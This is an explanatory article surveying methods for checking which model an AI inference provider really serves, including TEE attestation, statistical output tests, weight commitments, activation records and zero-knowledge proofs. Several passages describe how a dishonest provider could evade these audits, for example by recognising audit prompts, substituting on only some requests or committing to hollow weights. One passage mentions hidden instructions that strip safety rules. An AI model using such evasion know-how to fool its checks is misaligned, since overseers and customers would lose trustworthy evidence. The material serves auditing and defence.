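A chipmaker can revoke a stolen key only if it knows about the theft. The researchers reported their work to the chipmakers, but a criminal or a dishonest provider would keep the theft secret. *TEE Anchor* warns that even after a report, the chipmaker may take a while to update its list.

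No patch will remove deterministic encryption from existing processors. Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption with a microcode update, so Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

### Tying a machine to a guarded site

Because the hardware is hard to fix, several groups are trying to prove that a machine is somewhere attackers can't reach. Chuang and colleagues describe two approaches that blockchain services began to adopt after TEE.fail. One checks that the hardware is in a secure cloud environment, and the other accepts only particular processors known to be in safe locations.

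*TEE Anchor* works in the second way. Every processor has a unique identifier, which appears in its attestation evidence or in the chipmaker's certificates. The organization that runs the machine signs this identifier with its own key. The customer's software performs the usual attestation checks, then confirms that the organization has signed the processor's identifier.

This helps even against an attacker with a stolen attestation key, because the chipmaker's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from. If the key came from the attacker's own server, the forged evidence would carry that server's identifier, which no reputable data center has signed. The organization can also withdraw its signature when it sells a machine or suspects tampering, without waiting for the chipmaker. In tests on Intel hardware, the extra check added about five milliseconds.

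| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's cloud-specific signing keys | AMD and a registered cloud company | AMD processors only |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel processors only |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company, through a separate security chip or a virtual version of one | That component can have flaws of its own |
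| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organizations, by majority vote | Registering a machine is slow and costly |
| *TEE Anchor* | Any organization that manages machines | Customers must trust that organization's physical security |

The comparison comes largely from *TEE Anchor*, whose developers naturally favor their own design. *TEE Anchor* criticizes Data Center Execution Assurance, proposed in *Proof of Cloud* (2025), for needing 300 to 550 milliseconds to get a statement from the security component. That delay matters little if the customer checks once per session. The Alliance's slow registration can be an advantage, because its members may see where a machine is in person, whereas an owner can sign for a machine without any outsider seeing it.

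None of these methods protects customers from the party that vouches for the machine. *TEE Anchor* excludes from its threat model attackers who can physically reach an organization's own servers or who tamper with them before delivery. If a provider owns the building and signs for its own processors, its signature confirms who has the machines but gives a suspicious customer no new reason to trust the provider. A signature from an independent cloud company is more useful, because the provider would then need that company's cooperation to tamper with the hardware. Apple's ledger of the Google servers in Private Cloud Compute serves a similar purpose, although Apple's users still rely on Google to keep attackers away from the machines.

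## Testing which model is served from its outputs

A customer whose provider offers no attestation can still sample enough answers to test whether the service behaves like the model it advertises. This works because two models rarely produce words with exactly the same probabilities.

### Forms of model substitution

A provider that advertises the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 could answer from the 70-billion-parameter version. It could also serve the right model but quantize it, which saves memory and computing time by storing the weights at lower numerical precision, for example with 8 bits per number instead of 16. It could also serve a fine-tuned variant, whose weights have changed through extra training, or update the model without telling the customers who rely on the old one.

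Providers that swap in a different model usually do so to save money, but *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider might also redirect requests because the advertised model is overloaded. Some changes are accidents or sabotage. In 2025, the version of xAI's Grok on the social network X ran three times with altered hidden instructions. The company blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the third (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*).

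A customer cannot simply check that the service gives the same answer as a trusted copy of the model. Models normally choose each token partly at random, and small differences in GPU arithmetic can change the text even with the randomness turned off. Cai and colleagues tried this with 100 prompts, and the services' answers never exactly matched those of their own copies. Zhou and colleagues therefore define faithful service with a tolerance. For every prompt *x*:

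D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε

S(x) is the distribution of the service's answers, and M\*(x) is the distribution for the model the customer paid for. D is a distance measure that the contract would specify, and ε allows for harmless numerical differences.

### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a comparison of two samples. Among the defenses against substitution that Zhou and colleagues examined, this is the only one a customer can use without the provider's help. It works as follows:

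1. The auditor chooses some prompts. Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 at a time, each asking the model to continue a short passage from Wikipedia.
2. The auditor sends the prompts to the service several times and runs them on trusted reference weights with the same settings. An average of ten answers per prompt gives 250 answers from each source.
3. The auditor compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token.
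4. From these counts, the auditor calculates whether answers from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other source.
5. The auditor checks whether chance alone could plausibly produce a difference this large.

If *z* is a prompt *x* with its answer *y*, the count in the third step is:

k(z, z′) = Σᵢ 1{yᵢ = y′ᵢ} if x = x′, and 0 otherwise

The fourth step uses a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. With *N* answers in the reference set *P* and *N* in the service's set *Q*, it is:

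MMD = [Σ k(z, z′) within P + Σ k(z, z′) within Q] / (N(N − 1)) − 2 [Σ k(z, z′) between P and Q] / N²

If both sets come from the same model, the two parts roughly cancel. If the models differ, answers match better within each set than between them, and the statistic rises. The auditor repeatedly draws two sets from the reference weights and calculates the statistic for each pair to find out how large it gets by chance. If the service's value is higher than 95% of these values, the auditor concludes that the distributions differ.

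Counting matching positions is a crude way to compare texts, but it needed fewer samples than the four alternatives Gao and colleagues tried. With ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models.

The median hides a lot of variation. Commercial services often return text without showing how the model divided it into tokens, so the auditor has to compare characters instead, which makes the test weaker. Gao and colleagues measured its power in this harder setting, with Llama 3.1 8B as the advertised model:

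| What ran in place of Llama 3.1 8B | Power of the test |
|---|---|
| The same model in 4-bit precision | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, the previous version | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, a larger version | 75% |
| The same model with a watermark | 32% |
| The same model in 8-bit precision | 7% |

The test is set to raise a false alarm 5% of the time, so a 7% detection rate is barely better than chance. An auditor who finds nothing has good evidence against a swap to an unrelated model, but almost none against 8-bit quantization.

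Fine-tuning was easier to detect. The test detected one pass of training on 1,000 examples more than half the time. This held even when the training examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so an auditor may not need to guess what the provider trained the model on.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies in the summer of 2024, all serving Llama models, whose weights Meta had published. Because providers commonly run models in 16-bit precision, an endpoint failed only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit weights. Eleven failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's four. Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. Liang co-founded Together, but according to the paper, he did the work in his role at Stanford and no provider saw the results before publication.

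These results show that the outputs differed, but not why. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were, which could mean that Perplexity served a different model. Its answers were also unusually similar to one another, so it may instead have run the right model with a setting that reduced randomness. Together passed the test even though it had disclosed using quantization.

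The most expensive audit of a single endpoint cost $0.93, so cost is not a good reason to skip the test. A bigger problem is that the test repeats the same prompts, so a provider that noticed could answer them with the genuine model.

### The rank-based uniformity test

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that is harder for providers to recognize. The test sends each prompt only once and takes its prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, so the audit looks like ordinary traffic. A provider could still look for prompts from a public collection, so auditors are safer using ordinary prompts that nobody has published.

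The auditor generates most of the answers on a local copy of the advertised model. In the experiments, each audit sent 100 prompts to the service once each and generated 100 answers per prompt on the local copy, for a total of 10,000 local answers. All answers were at most 30 tokens long.

The auditor then scores every answer by how predictable it is to the local model. At each position, the local model ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that appear in the answer, so an answer full of unlikely tokens gets a high score.

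Next, the auditor finds where the service's score falls among the local scores for the same prompt. If sᵢ is the service's score on prompt *i* and sᵢⱼ are the *m* local scores, then:

rᵢ = (1/m) [number of sᵢⱼ below sᵢ + Uᵢ × number of sᵢⱼ equal to sᵢ]

Uᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the service runs the advertised model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local ones, so the values of *r* should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the service tends to choose words that the advertised model finds unlikely, too many values will be close to 1. The auditor sorts the *n* values and measures how uneven they are with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

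ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

A value too large to be plausible by chance means that the service differs from the local copy.

Zhu and colleagues compared their test with model equality testing, using 100 requests to the service for each. They varied the share of requests that went to a substitute and averaged each test's power over all shares from 0 to 100%. For a 4-bit version of Gemma 2 9B, the new test averaged 0.39 and model equality testing 0.21. For 4-bit Llama 3.2 3B, the two were almost equal, at 0.64 and 0.63. The new test was also good at detecting hidden instructions to ignore the model's safety rules, averaging 0.86 to 0.90. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit versions of the models.

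On live services, the new test flagged Llama 3.2 3B in 96% of trials at Nebius and 99% at Novita. Model equality testing flagged Mistral 7B at Hugging Face's service in every trial, while the new test flagged it in only 19%. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After Zhu and colleagues put the space back, model equality testing flagged the service in only 21% of trials, so an auditor who skipped this check might have mistaken the missing space for a substituted model.

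Zhu and colleagues did not test their method against a provider that knows how it works. Such a provider might send the genuine model any prompt likely to produce an unusual score.

### Why subtle and partial substitution is hard to catch

Cai and colleagues compared the main methods in 2025, before the rank-based test existed. They looked mostly at quantization, a realistic way for a provider to save money, and at ways a dishonest provider could avoid detection.

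| Method | Result with quantized models | How a provider could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Training a classifier to recognize a model's writing | About 50% accuracy, the same as guessing | Serve a compressed version of the same model |
| Asking the model what it is | It usually names its family and developer, but not its size or precision | Add a hidden instruction to claim another identity |
| Model equality testing | Less than 20% power for the smaller models tested | Substitute on only some requests |
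| Benchmark scores | Scores nearly the same as the original's | Recognize the benchmark questions and give them to the genuine model |
| Comparing token probabilities | The strongest evidence, but noisy | Stop disclosing the probabilities |

Classifiers work well when the models differ a lot. In earlier research, the same kind of classifier was about 98% accurate at telling different models apart and about 80% accurate at telling larger and smaller models from one family apart. Quantization leaves a model's writing style almost unchanged, so the classifier has almost nothing to learn from.

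Benchmarks can also fail to distinguish a model from its 8-bit version. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit version 77.8%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the 8-bit version scored higher, 33.2% to 29.6%. A provider that does not disclose its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, could also blame a low score on that setting.

Partial substitution makes detection harder still. If the provider uses the genuine model for a share *p* of requests, the customer sees a mixture:

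P(mixed) = p · P(genuine) + (1 − p) · P(substitute)

The closer *p* is to 1, the more the mixture looks like the genuine model. Cai and colleagues tested such mixtures using Llama models with 70 billion parameters. Model equality testing had some ability to detect the 8-bit versions of these models, but it did no better than chance when only 20% of the answers came from them. A provider could also lower this share whenever it suspected an audit. But evading detection this way limits the provider's savings, because substituting on one request in five can save at most a fifth of the cost of running the model.

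Token probabilities contain more information than text because they show the probability the model assigned to each token. An auditor with the reference weights can often use these probabilities to detect quantization or a small version change. However, they also vary with the GPU, the serving software and the other requests being processed. Many services do not disclose token probabilities. In March 2025, these included Anthropic, Mistral, Nebius and Amazon's Bedrock.

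Cai and colleagues concluded that no output test could reliably catch a determined provider, and they suggested trusted hardware instead. Their conclusion about output tests still seems right for 8-bit quantization, which the rank-based test also missed, but too pessimistic for crude substitution, which several cheap tests can detect.

### The audit of unofficial services

Crude substitution does seem to happen among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies "shadow APIs", which are services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 in places where the official service is unavailable and don't document where they send requests. This definition excludes OpenRouter and other resellers that disclose their routes.

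They searched the code published with papers from two major AI conferences, then looked on GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses. They found 17 services, used in 187 research papers, of which 116 had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three popular services between September and December 2025. Their main tool was LLMmap, a fingerprinting program that sends a set of specially designed questions and finds which known model gives the most similar answers. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model, but unusually poorly.

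Some of the mismatches look like attempts to save money. One service's GPT-4o mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and two services seemed to send requests for DeepSeek's reasoning model to its ordinary chat model. But one service's GPT-5 mini matched the larger GPT-5, a substitution unlikely to save money, so the 45.83% figure should not be read simply as a rate of fraud.

LLMmap is less reliable at identifying a substitute model than at detecting that something is different, because it can only choose from models in its reference set. At two services, it matched the model offered as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, another small open model. But the services' accuracy on a hard mathematics competition was only 2 to 8 percentage points below that of the official GPT-5, which seems far too high for GLM-4-9B. The services may have been using some other model, or sending only some requests to a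 substitute.

Zhang and colleagues built six endpoints of their own, three honest and three dishonest, to estimate the error rates. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed the dishonest ones 5% of the time. For model equality testing, the figures were 4.67% and 18.67%. Errors this small are unlikely to explain 11 mismatches in 24, although six endpoints cannot represent everything a reseller might do.

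An endpoint can also pass an identity test and still perform badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three services, but its accuracy on a set of medical exam questions fell from 83.82% at Google's official service to about 37% at each of the three. Zhang and colleagues suspect the services were running the real model with little or no time to reason, but they could not confirm this. Customers should test a service on tasks like their own as well as check the model's identity.

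The services' prices did not predict how much accuracy fell. One service charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but its answers matched a different Gemini model.

This could seriously affect research. In one test of a method for getting around safety training, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while the unofficial versions scored about 0.67. A safety researcher using one of these services would have underestimated the risk from Google's model. Zhang and colleagues do not show that any particular paper reached a wrong conclusion, and do not extend their findings to the 14 services they did not test.

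### What customers can learn about closed models

The rank-based test requires a local copy of the advertised model. Model equality testing needs only reference answers, but it can check a model's identity only if those answers come from a trusted source. Anyone can download Llama's weights and generate the answers themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the weights of their leading models, so customers must get reference answers for those models from another source.

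A customer who buys through a reseller can get reference answers from the official service, as Zhang and colleagues did in their audit. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask the model to choose from a small set of options, such as numbers, letters or colors. Models pick some options more often than others even when asked to choose at random, and these preferences differ between models. The auditor asks five such questions 50 times each, then compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from the official service.

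A chi-squared test gives each question *j* a p-value pⱼ, the probability of a difference at least that large if the two services behave the same way. The method then combines the *J* questions:

T = (1/J) Σⱼ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)]

A very small p-value adds a lot of evidence and one near ½ adds almost none, so one revealing question can be enough. Miao and colleagues tested every possible swap among 16 recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, and on average the evidence was clear for each swap. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models whose costs they calculated.

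The method has two important weaknesses. Changing a setting or adding hidden instructions can make a service fail the test even if it runs the right model. And a reseller could learn to recognize the unusual questions and send them to the official service.

Passing this test shows that a reseller behaves like the official service, but not which weights the official service runs. If a provider served a compressed model to everyone without disclosing it, an honest reseller would serve the same compressed model and pass the test.

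A customer who buys directly from the provider can only compare the service with its own past, as Zhou and colleagues note. This can be extremely cheap. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent services the single letter "x" every hour, asked for one token in reply, and recorded the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. They averaged each token's log probability over two periods and calculated the mean difference across the *n* tokens:

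S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|

In experiments on small open models, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking one endpoint every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

The researchers monitored 189 endpoints at ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which customers might have expected to be the most stable. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

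The method cannot distinguish a new model from new GPU software, and only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter returned the probabilities it needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) removes the need for these probabilities by finding prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the model's most likely next token. A small change to the model can break the tie, which is visible in the output text. This method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones.

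An alert from either method gives a customer a specific date to ask the provider about. A long record without alerts is less informative, because a provider that had served a compressed model since launch would produce the same record.

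## Tying a response to particular model weights

Customers may want stronger evidence than output tests, which usually miss 8-bit compression and can't independently check a closed model. The provider can supply it by publishing a fingerprint of the model's weights in advance, then showing that those weights produced a particular response.

### Committing to the weights

The published fingerprint is a commitment. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, give a simple form, a hash of the data *m* joined to a random value *r*:

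c = Hash(m ‖ r)

The commitment hides the weights, so a competitor can't work them out from *c*. It also binds the provider, who has no practical way to find different weights that produce the same *c*.

The commitment is very informative if the customer knows which weights file to expect. A customer using an open model such as Llama can hash the public weights and compare the result with the hash the provider reports. Even an honest provider would fail this check if it served a compressed copy, because compression changes the file.

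For a closed model, outsiders have no weights file to compare with the provider's hash. The hash doesn't show who trained the model, how many parameters it has or how well it answers questions. A provider could compress its best model before committing to it, and every later check would pass. The commitment still prevents the provider from secretly changing the model afterwards, as long as a TEE, records of the computation or a zero-knowledge proof shows that it is using the committed weights.

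### Measuring the weights inside a TEE

A TEE can link responses to a commitment by hashing the weights as it loads them. Because an ordinary attestation covers only what the machine loads at launch, the attested program has to do this hashing itself and refuse to serve weights with the wrong hash. Somebody also has to review that program, because it could check the hash of a larger model and then send most prompts to a smaller one.

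Cai and colleagues write that customers would need open-source software components, measurements of both the serving software and the weights, and a way to obtain or verify the model's hash. The provider can keep the weights secret. In a test of Llama 3 8B on an H100, turning on the TEE reduced throughput by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with one. The 3% figure matters more to a busy provider. However, Yin and Wang later measured much larger losses for some models on newer GPUs.

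This method can cover every request, but the customer has to trust the chip maker and whoever guards the machine. A provider that extracted an attestation key, as the TEE.fail researchers did, could sign a report naming any weights. Guo and colleagues also object that GPU TEEs are limited to certain Nvidia chips, so providers that use other accelerators might have to redesign their systems at considerable cost.

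### Recording traces of the computation

A model computes many intermediate values, called activations, as it processes a prompt and generates a token. Different weights produce different activations, so a record of the activations can show which model ran.

TOPLOC, a method from 2025, saves a compact record of the largest activations in the model's last layer. A checker runs the prompt and the finished response through its own copy of the model and compares the results with the record, allowing for small differences between GPUs. This is much faster than generating the response again, because the checker can process all the text in one pass. But the checker needs the weights, the readable prompt and a powerful GPU. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) puts the GPU memory required at 71 gigabytes for a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

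TensorCommitments is designed to remove the need for that GPU. The provider commits to the whole model's activations and sends the customer a short value along with the response. The checker then picks some layers and asks the provider to reveal particular entries. It confirms that these entries match the commitment and recalculates them from the model's weights, allowing for small rounding errors.

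The recalculation is essential because a provider could run a cheaper model and commit to that model's activations, and the entries would still match the commitment. Baser and colleagues acknowledge that the commitment checks on their own "do not establish provenance."

The checker also has to choose the layers after the provider has committed, and partly at random. If it always checked the most important layers, a provider that knew this could cheat in the others. For a provider that has tampered with one layer, the probability of passing is at most:

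Pr(pass) ≤ 1 − p[1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ]

Here *p* is the probability that the checker picks that layer, ρ is the share of the layer's entries that are wrong, and *k* is the number of entries the checker samples. The formula ignores the negligible chance that the provider breaks the cryptography. A provider that changes only a few entries has a good chance of avoiding detection unless *k* is large.

On an inference that took about ten seconds, TensorCommitments added 0.1 seconds for the provider and 12 milliseconds for the checker. It detected 96% of attacks, compared with 83% for TOPLOC. The biggest improvement was in detecting tampering with the prompt. Baser and colleagues chose the attacks, so these results do not show how either method would perform against a provider that had studied it.

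Both methods require giving the checker the weights. This is easy for an open model, but a company with a closed model would have to find an auditor it trusted with its most valuable asset. TensorCommitments also needs a trusted party to run a one-time setup and keep the setup's secret values hidden.

### How an IMMACULATE audit works

IMMACULATE lets an auditor check a closed model without seeing its weights. It relies on the fact that a provider can save much money only by cheating often, so a random sample of requests should be enough to catch it. An audit proceeds as follows:

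1. The provider publishes a hash of the full-precision version of its model.
2. For every request, the server saves the scores from which the model chooses each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, it also saves the scores for choosing which parts of the model handle each token. It returns a commitment to these scores along with the response.
3. The auditor sends requests that look like those of an ordinary customer. After receiving a response, the auditor identifies itself and asks for a proof.
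4. The provider runs the request again on the full-precision model, forcing it to make the same choices, and calculates how far the new scores are from the saved ones.
5. The provider proves that it used the committed weights and scores, and that the response and the number of tokens it billed follow from them. The auditor sees how large the differences were, but not the weights or the scores.

The second step has to come before the third so that the provider commits to its scores before it knows which requests the auditor sent. Forcing the same choices is necessary because a tiny rounding difference can change one token, and the two answers may then have little in common.

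The remaining differences show how closely the server followed the committed model. Guo and colleagues measured them with the total variation distance, which is 0 when two sets of token probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. For Llama 3 70B in ordinary 16-bit precision, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps. That share rose to 1.7% in 8-bit precision and to 11% when Llama 3 8B replaced the 70B model.

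For a response with *T* steps, the auditor calculates the share whose distance is above a threshold t₁:

p(t₁) = (number of steps with distance above t₁) / T

If this share exceeds a second threshold, t₂, the auditor flags the response. With these thresholds, the auditor flagged 1.3% to 10.3% of the 8-bit responses, depending on the model and the type of question, and 42% to 99% of the responses from a smaller model.

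A detection rate of 1% sounds poor, but the auditor can send many requests. If the provider cheats on a share α of requests, the auditor detects a share *d* of those, and η is the acceptable chance of missing the cheating altogether, the number of requests needed is:

N = log η / log(1 − αd)

With α = 10%, *d* = 1% and η = 5%, *N* is about 3,000. *N* doesn't grow with the size of the service, so for a provider that handles billions of requests a day, the audits would be a tiny fraction of traffic.

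To avoid accusing an honest provider, Guo and colleagues suggest allowing up to three flagged responses out of 3,000 a day. An honest provider would then have at most a one-in-ten-million chance of failing on a given day. A provider that cheated on a tenth of requests would have at least a 30% chance of failing each day and almost no chance of passing every day for a month. The figure for honest providers assumes that the test wrongly flags fewer than one response in 100,000. That rate is uncertain because Guo and colleagues saw no false alarms in their few thousand test requests and had to extrapolate.

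The server has to store only about a kilobyte per token, and recording reduced throughput by 1% or less. The proofs, however, take 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary inference on a GPU.

Guo and colleagues describe IMMACULATE as working without trusted hardware, but in their experiments they ran the proof step inside an Intel TDX TEE. An auditor using that version would still depend on Intel's attestation, although the provider could serve the model on any GPU. A zero-knowledge proof could replace the TEE but would require much more computation.

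The method also assumes that the provider cheats on at least 10% of requests and can't recognize the auditor. It is therefore a reasonable check on a provider that wants to cut costs across its whole service. A provider that substituted a model for only one small customer would probably go undetected.

IMMACULATE should also detect a provider that bills for hidden reasoning tokens the model never produced. Guo and colleagues give a mathematical argument for this but did not test it. Output tests can't catch this kind of overbilling because it doesn't show in the text of the answer.

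### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

With a zero-knowledge proof, the customer doesn't need to trust an auditor or a chip maker. The provider expresses the model's whole calculation as a set of equations, then proves that it knows weights that match the commitment and produce the response from the customer's prompt. The weights stay secret, but in zkLLM the provider must make the architecture public, including the number and size of the layers.

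The provider does almost all of the work. For a 13-billion-parameter model, zkLLM took over 13 minutes on an A100 GPU to generate a proof of only about 200 kilobytes. Baser and colleagues report that checking it takes about four seconds.

Newer systems can handle much larger models. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve, a system built by a different team, can prove the output of a model with 400 billion parameters. Proving takes about 72 times as long as an ordinary server needs to process the prompt.

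Song's main objection to these systems is that they prove a different calculation from the one providers run. GPUs work with rounded decimal numbers, while these systems use whole-number versions of the model. In one system Song cites, the whole-number version chose the same token as the ordinary model only about 85% of the time. An honest provider could therefore give a genuine answer and be unable to prove it. To avoid this, it would have to serve the whole-number version, which Guo and colleagues consider too inefficient on modern GPUs.

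### FlashProve-Next and closed production models

Song, an independent researcher, published FlashProve-Next in November 2026. It is meant to let the provider keep using its normal serving software without revealing its secrets. The provider commits once to the weights, the number formats, the hidden instructions and the rule for choosing tokens. While the model answers, the software records the model's intermediate values. Afterwards, a separate program commits to this record and proves that a random sample of steps was correct.

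For each sampled step, the proof calculates the expected result from the inputs the server actually used and allows for a limited rounding error. Errors from earlier steps don't build up in the comparison, so the method can work with ordinary GPU arithmetic.

A valid proof shows that the provider has a record of a computation that fits the committed model and leads to this response. It also shows that the shares of faulty computation and wrongly chosen tokens are below published limits, both 50% by default. A provider could therefore skip just under half of the computation on every request, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass.

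Song defends this limit by arguing that realistic ways of saving money affect almost the whole computation. In tests with Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with about 600 million parameters, swapping in another model or compressing the weights made all of the computation count as faulty. This happens because the design also counts a step as faulty if certain earlier steps that feed into it are wrong.

If a share σ of the computation is faulty, the chance that at least one of *k* samples exposes it is:

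1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

The standard version derives its samples from the provider's own commitment so that anyone can check the proof later. However, a cheating provider could keep making new commitments until the samples missed its faults. Twenty samples would almost always catch a provider with σ = 50% on the first attempt, but the standard version uses 315 to make repeated attempts impractical. Lowering the limit to 10% would take 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much work. Another version uses 153 samples and an unpredictable number that the client or auditor supplies after the provider has committed, but its guarantee is weaker.

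Song has produced proofs of complete replies only for two small models:

| Model and number of samples | Total proving time | Size of the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, 315 | 3,878 s | 150 MB | 12.0 s |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 153 | 570 s | 8 MB | 10.8 s |
| Qwen3-4B, 6 | 273 s | 8 MB | 7.2 s |

The first test used a slower GPU than the other two, so the software improved less than the table suggests. Six samples are too few for a serious guarantee, and the result for Qwen3-4B mainly shows that the software can handle a larger model. On a model with 30 billion parameters, Song tested only one component. That test disclosed some of the weights and did not link the calculation to the answer.

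With 153 samples, proving took about 103 times as long as generating the reply. Song therefore suggests proving no more than 1% of replies, which would keep the total time spent on proving roughly equal to the time spent on serving. Recording the intermediate values also slowed Qwen3-4B by 1% to 13%, most when the server handled several long prompts at once.

In a separate test with 12 samples, the checking software accepted one honest reply and rejected 13 dishonest ones, including some from a 4-bit model and others with skipped layers or altered hidden instructions. Song also checked millions of calculations from honest servers and found no false rejections. However, the default settings of PyTorch, a common AI programming library, produced rounding errors up to 39 times the allowed limit on some calculations. An honest provider that left those settings unchanged might be unable to prove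 its answers. Correcting the settings reduced throughput by 1–3%.

Long documents make verification harder. With about 32,000 tokens of text, Song estimated that a provider could skip up to 37% of the computation without exceeding the allowed error. That estimate assumes the provider knows in advance which parts it can safely ignore, so the real savings would probably be smaller.

Song used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify many of the security arguments. But the argument that the faster version keeps all the provider's secrets is still incomplete, and that version also reveals the general shape of the model. A company with a closed model would probably want both problems fixed before using it.

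### How the methods compare

| Method | Cost to the provider | What the provider must reveal | What the customer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE that measures weights | Usually a modest loss of speed | The hash, and the serving software to reviewers | The chip maker, the reviewers and whoever guards the machine |
| TOPLOC | A fraction of a second per answer | The weights and the prompt, to the checker | The checker, if it is someone else |
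| TensorCommitments | About 1% of inference time | The weights, to the checker | The one-time setup and the checker |
| IMMACULATE | At most 1% of throughput, plus slow proofs for audited requests | The hash and the size of the differences | The auditor and, as tested, Intel |
| zkLLM | Over 13 minutes per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model | The architecture | The mathematics and the checking software |
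| FlashProve-Next | About 100 times the cost of inference for each proven reply, on a very small model | The general shape of the model | The mathematics, the checking software and the published limits |

For an open model, TensorCommitments looks like a good choice, because anyone can get the weights and the checks take little compute. For a closed model, a TEE is the most practical option if the customer wants evidence about every response. IMMACULATE could suit a regulator or a large customer that wants to check a whole service and can tolerate some dependence on Intel.

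### Valid proofs for hollow models

A valid proof can still mislead customers about what they are buying. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, consider a provider that announces the architecture of a large model and commits to weights that make much of it do nothing useful. The provider then answers customers with a small model that gives identical outputs. Its proofs are valid because the committed weights do produce those answers.

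Gong and colleagues demonstrated this with a small six-layer model presented as one with twelve layers and twice the width. The disguised model took no longer to run than the original. An ordinary model of the claimed size took 2.4 times as long to process a prompt and 3.1 times as long to generate tokens.

The provider still had to produce proofs for a large model, which took almost five times as long as proofs for the small one. The deception therefore makes most sense when customers ask for proofs only occasionally. Gong and colleagues knew of no company selling real-time zero-knowledge proofs of model responses, so the warning applies to future services.

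The cryptography works as intended here. The proof shows that the answer matches the committed weights, but not how much work the provider did. Some companies have said that such proofs show more than this. Gong and colleagues quote a glossary from Ledger, a cryptocurrency wallet maker, that says the certificate contains the model's size and confirms "that a certain computation has been done."

How much this matters depends on why the customer cares about the model's size. Someone who chose the service after testing its answers still gets answers of that quality. The paper's reviewers made a similar point and added that customers might notice a large exaggeration, while a small one might not save the provider much. Gong and colleagues replied that even modest savings add up for a large service. The problem is more serious if a contract sets the price by the number of parameters. The attack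 does not apply to models with public weights.

Gong and colleagues offer only partial remedies. The provider could also prove that its weights are not mostly zeros, but this would be expensive, and weights that do no useful work could still pass. Auditors could send difficult prompts without warning, or switch off parts of the model to see whether the answers change. These tests would make cheating riskier without ruling it out. A TEE could show that the provider ran the announced computation, but customers would have to trust the hardware again.

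FlashProve-Next shows only that a response came from the model the provider committed to. It hides most of the architecture and does not establish the model's size, so customers have to judge the model's quality in some other way.

### What a signed receipt proves

A signed receipt takes much less computation than any of these proofs, but it ties a response to a request rather than to particular model weights. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes adding such receipts to existing AI services. The customer's software asks for a receipt when it sends a request, and the provider returns the response with a signature over two hashes, one of the request and one of the response. The customer's software then recalculates both hashes and compares them with the signed ones.

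This would expose a reseller that secretly changed the prompt or the answer. A reseller with a good reason to make changes, such as removing private information, can sign its own receipt for each one, so the customer can see who made the change and decide whether to trust them.

Many services send a response in pieces, so AEX links the pieces in a chain:

chainᵢ = SHA-256(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ Hᵢ)

Hᵢ is a hash of piece *i* and its position. Removing, adding or reordering pieces changes the final value, which the provider signs. If the response ends without that signature, the customer knows it may be incomplete.

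The receipt does not show which weights produced the answer or whether the provider added hidden instructions. A provider could run a smaller model and sign a valid receipt for its output. Song rejects receipts as evidence of honest computation because the party that may be cheating issues them. Guan does not claim that receipts provide this evidence, and presents AEX as an addition to TEEs and output tests.

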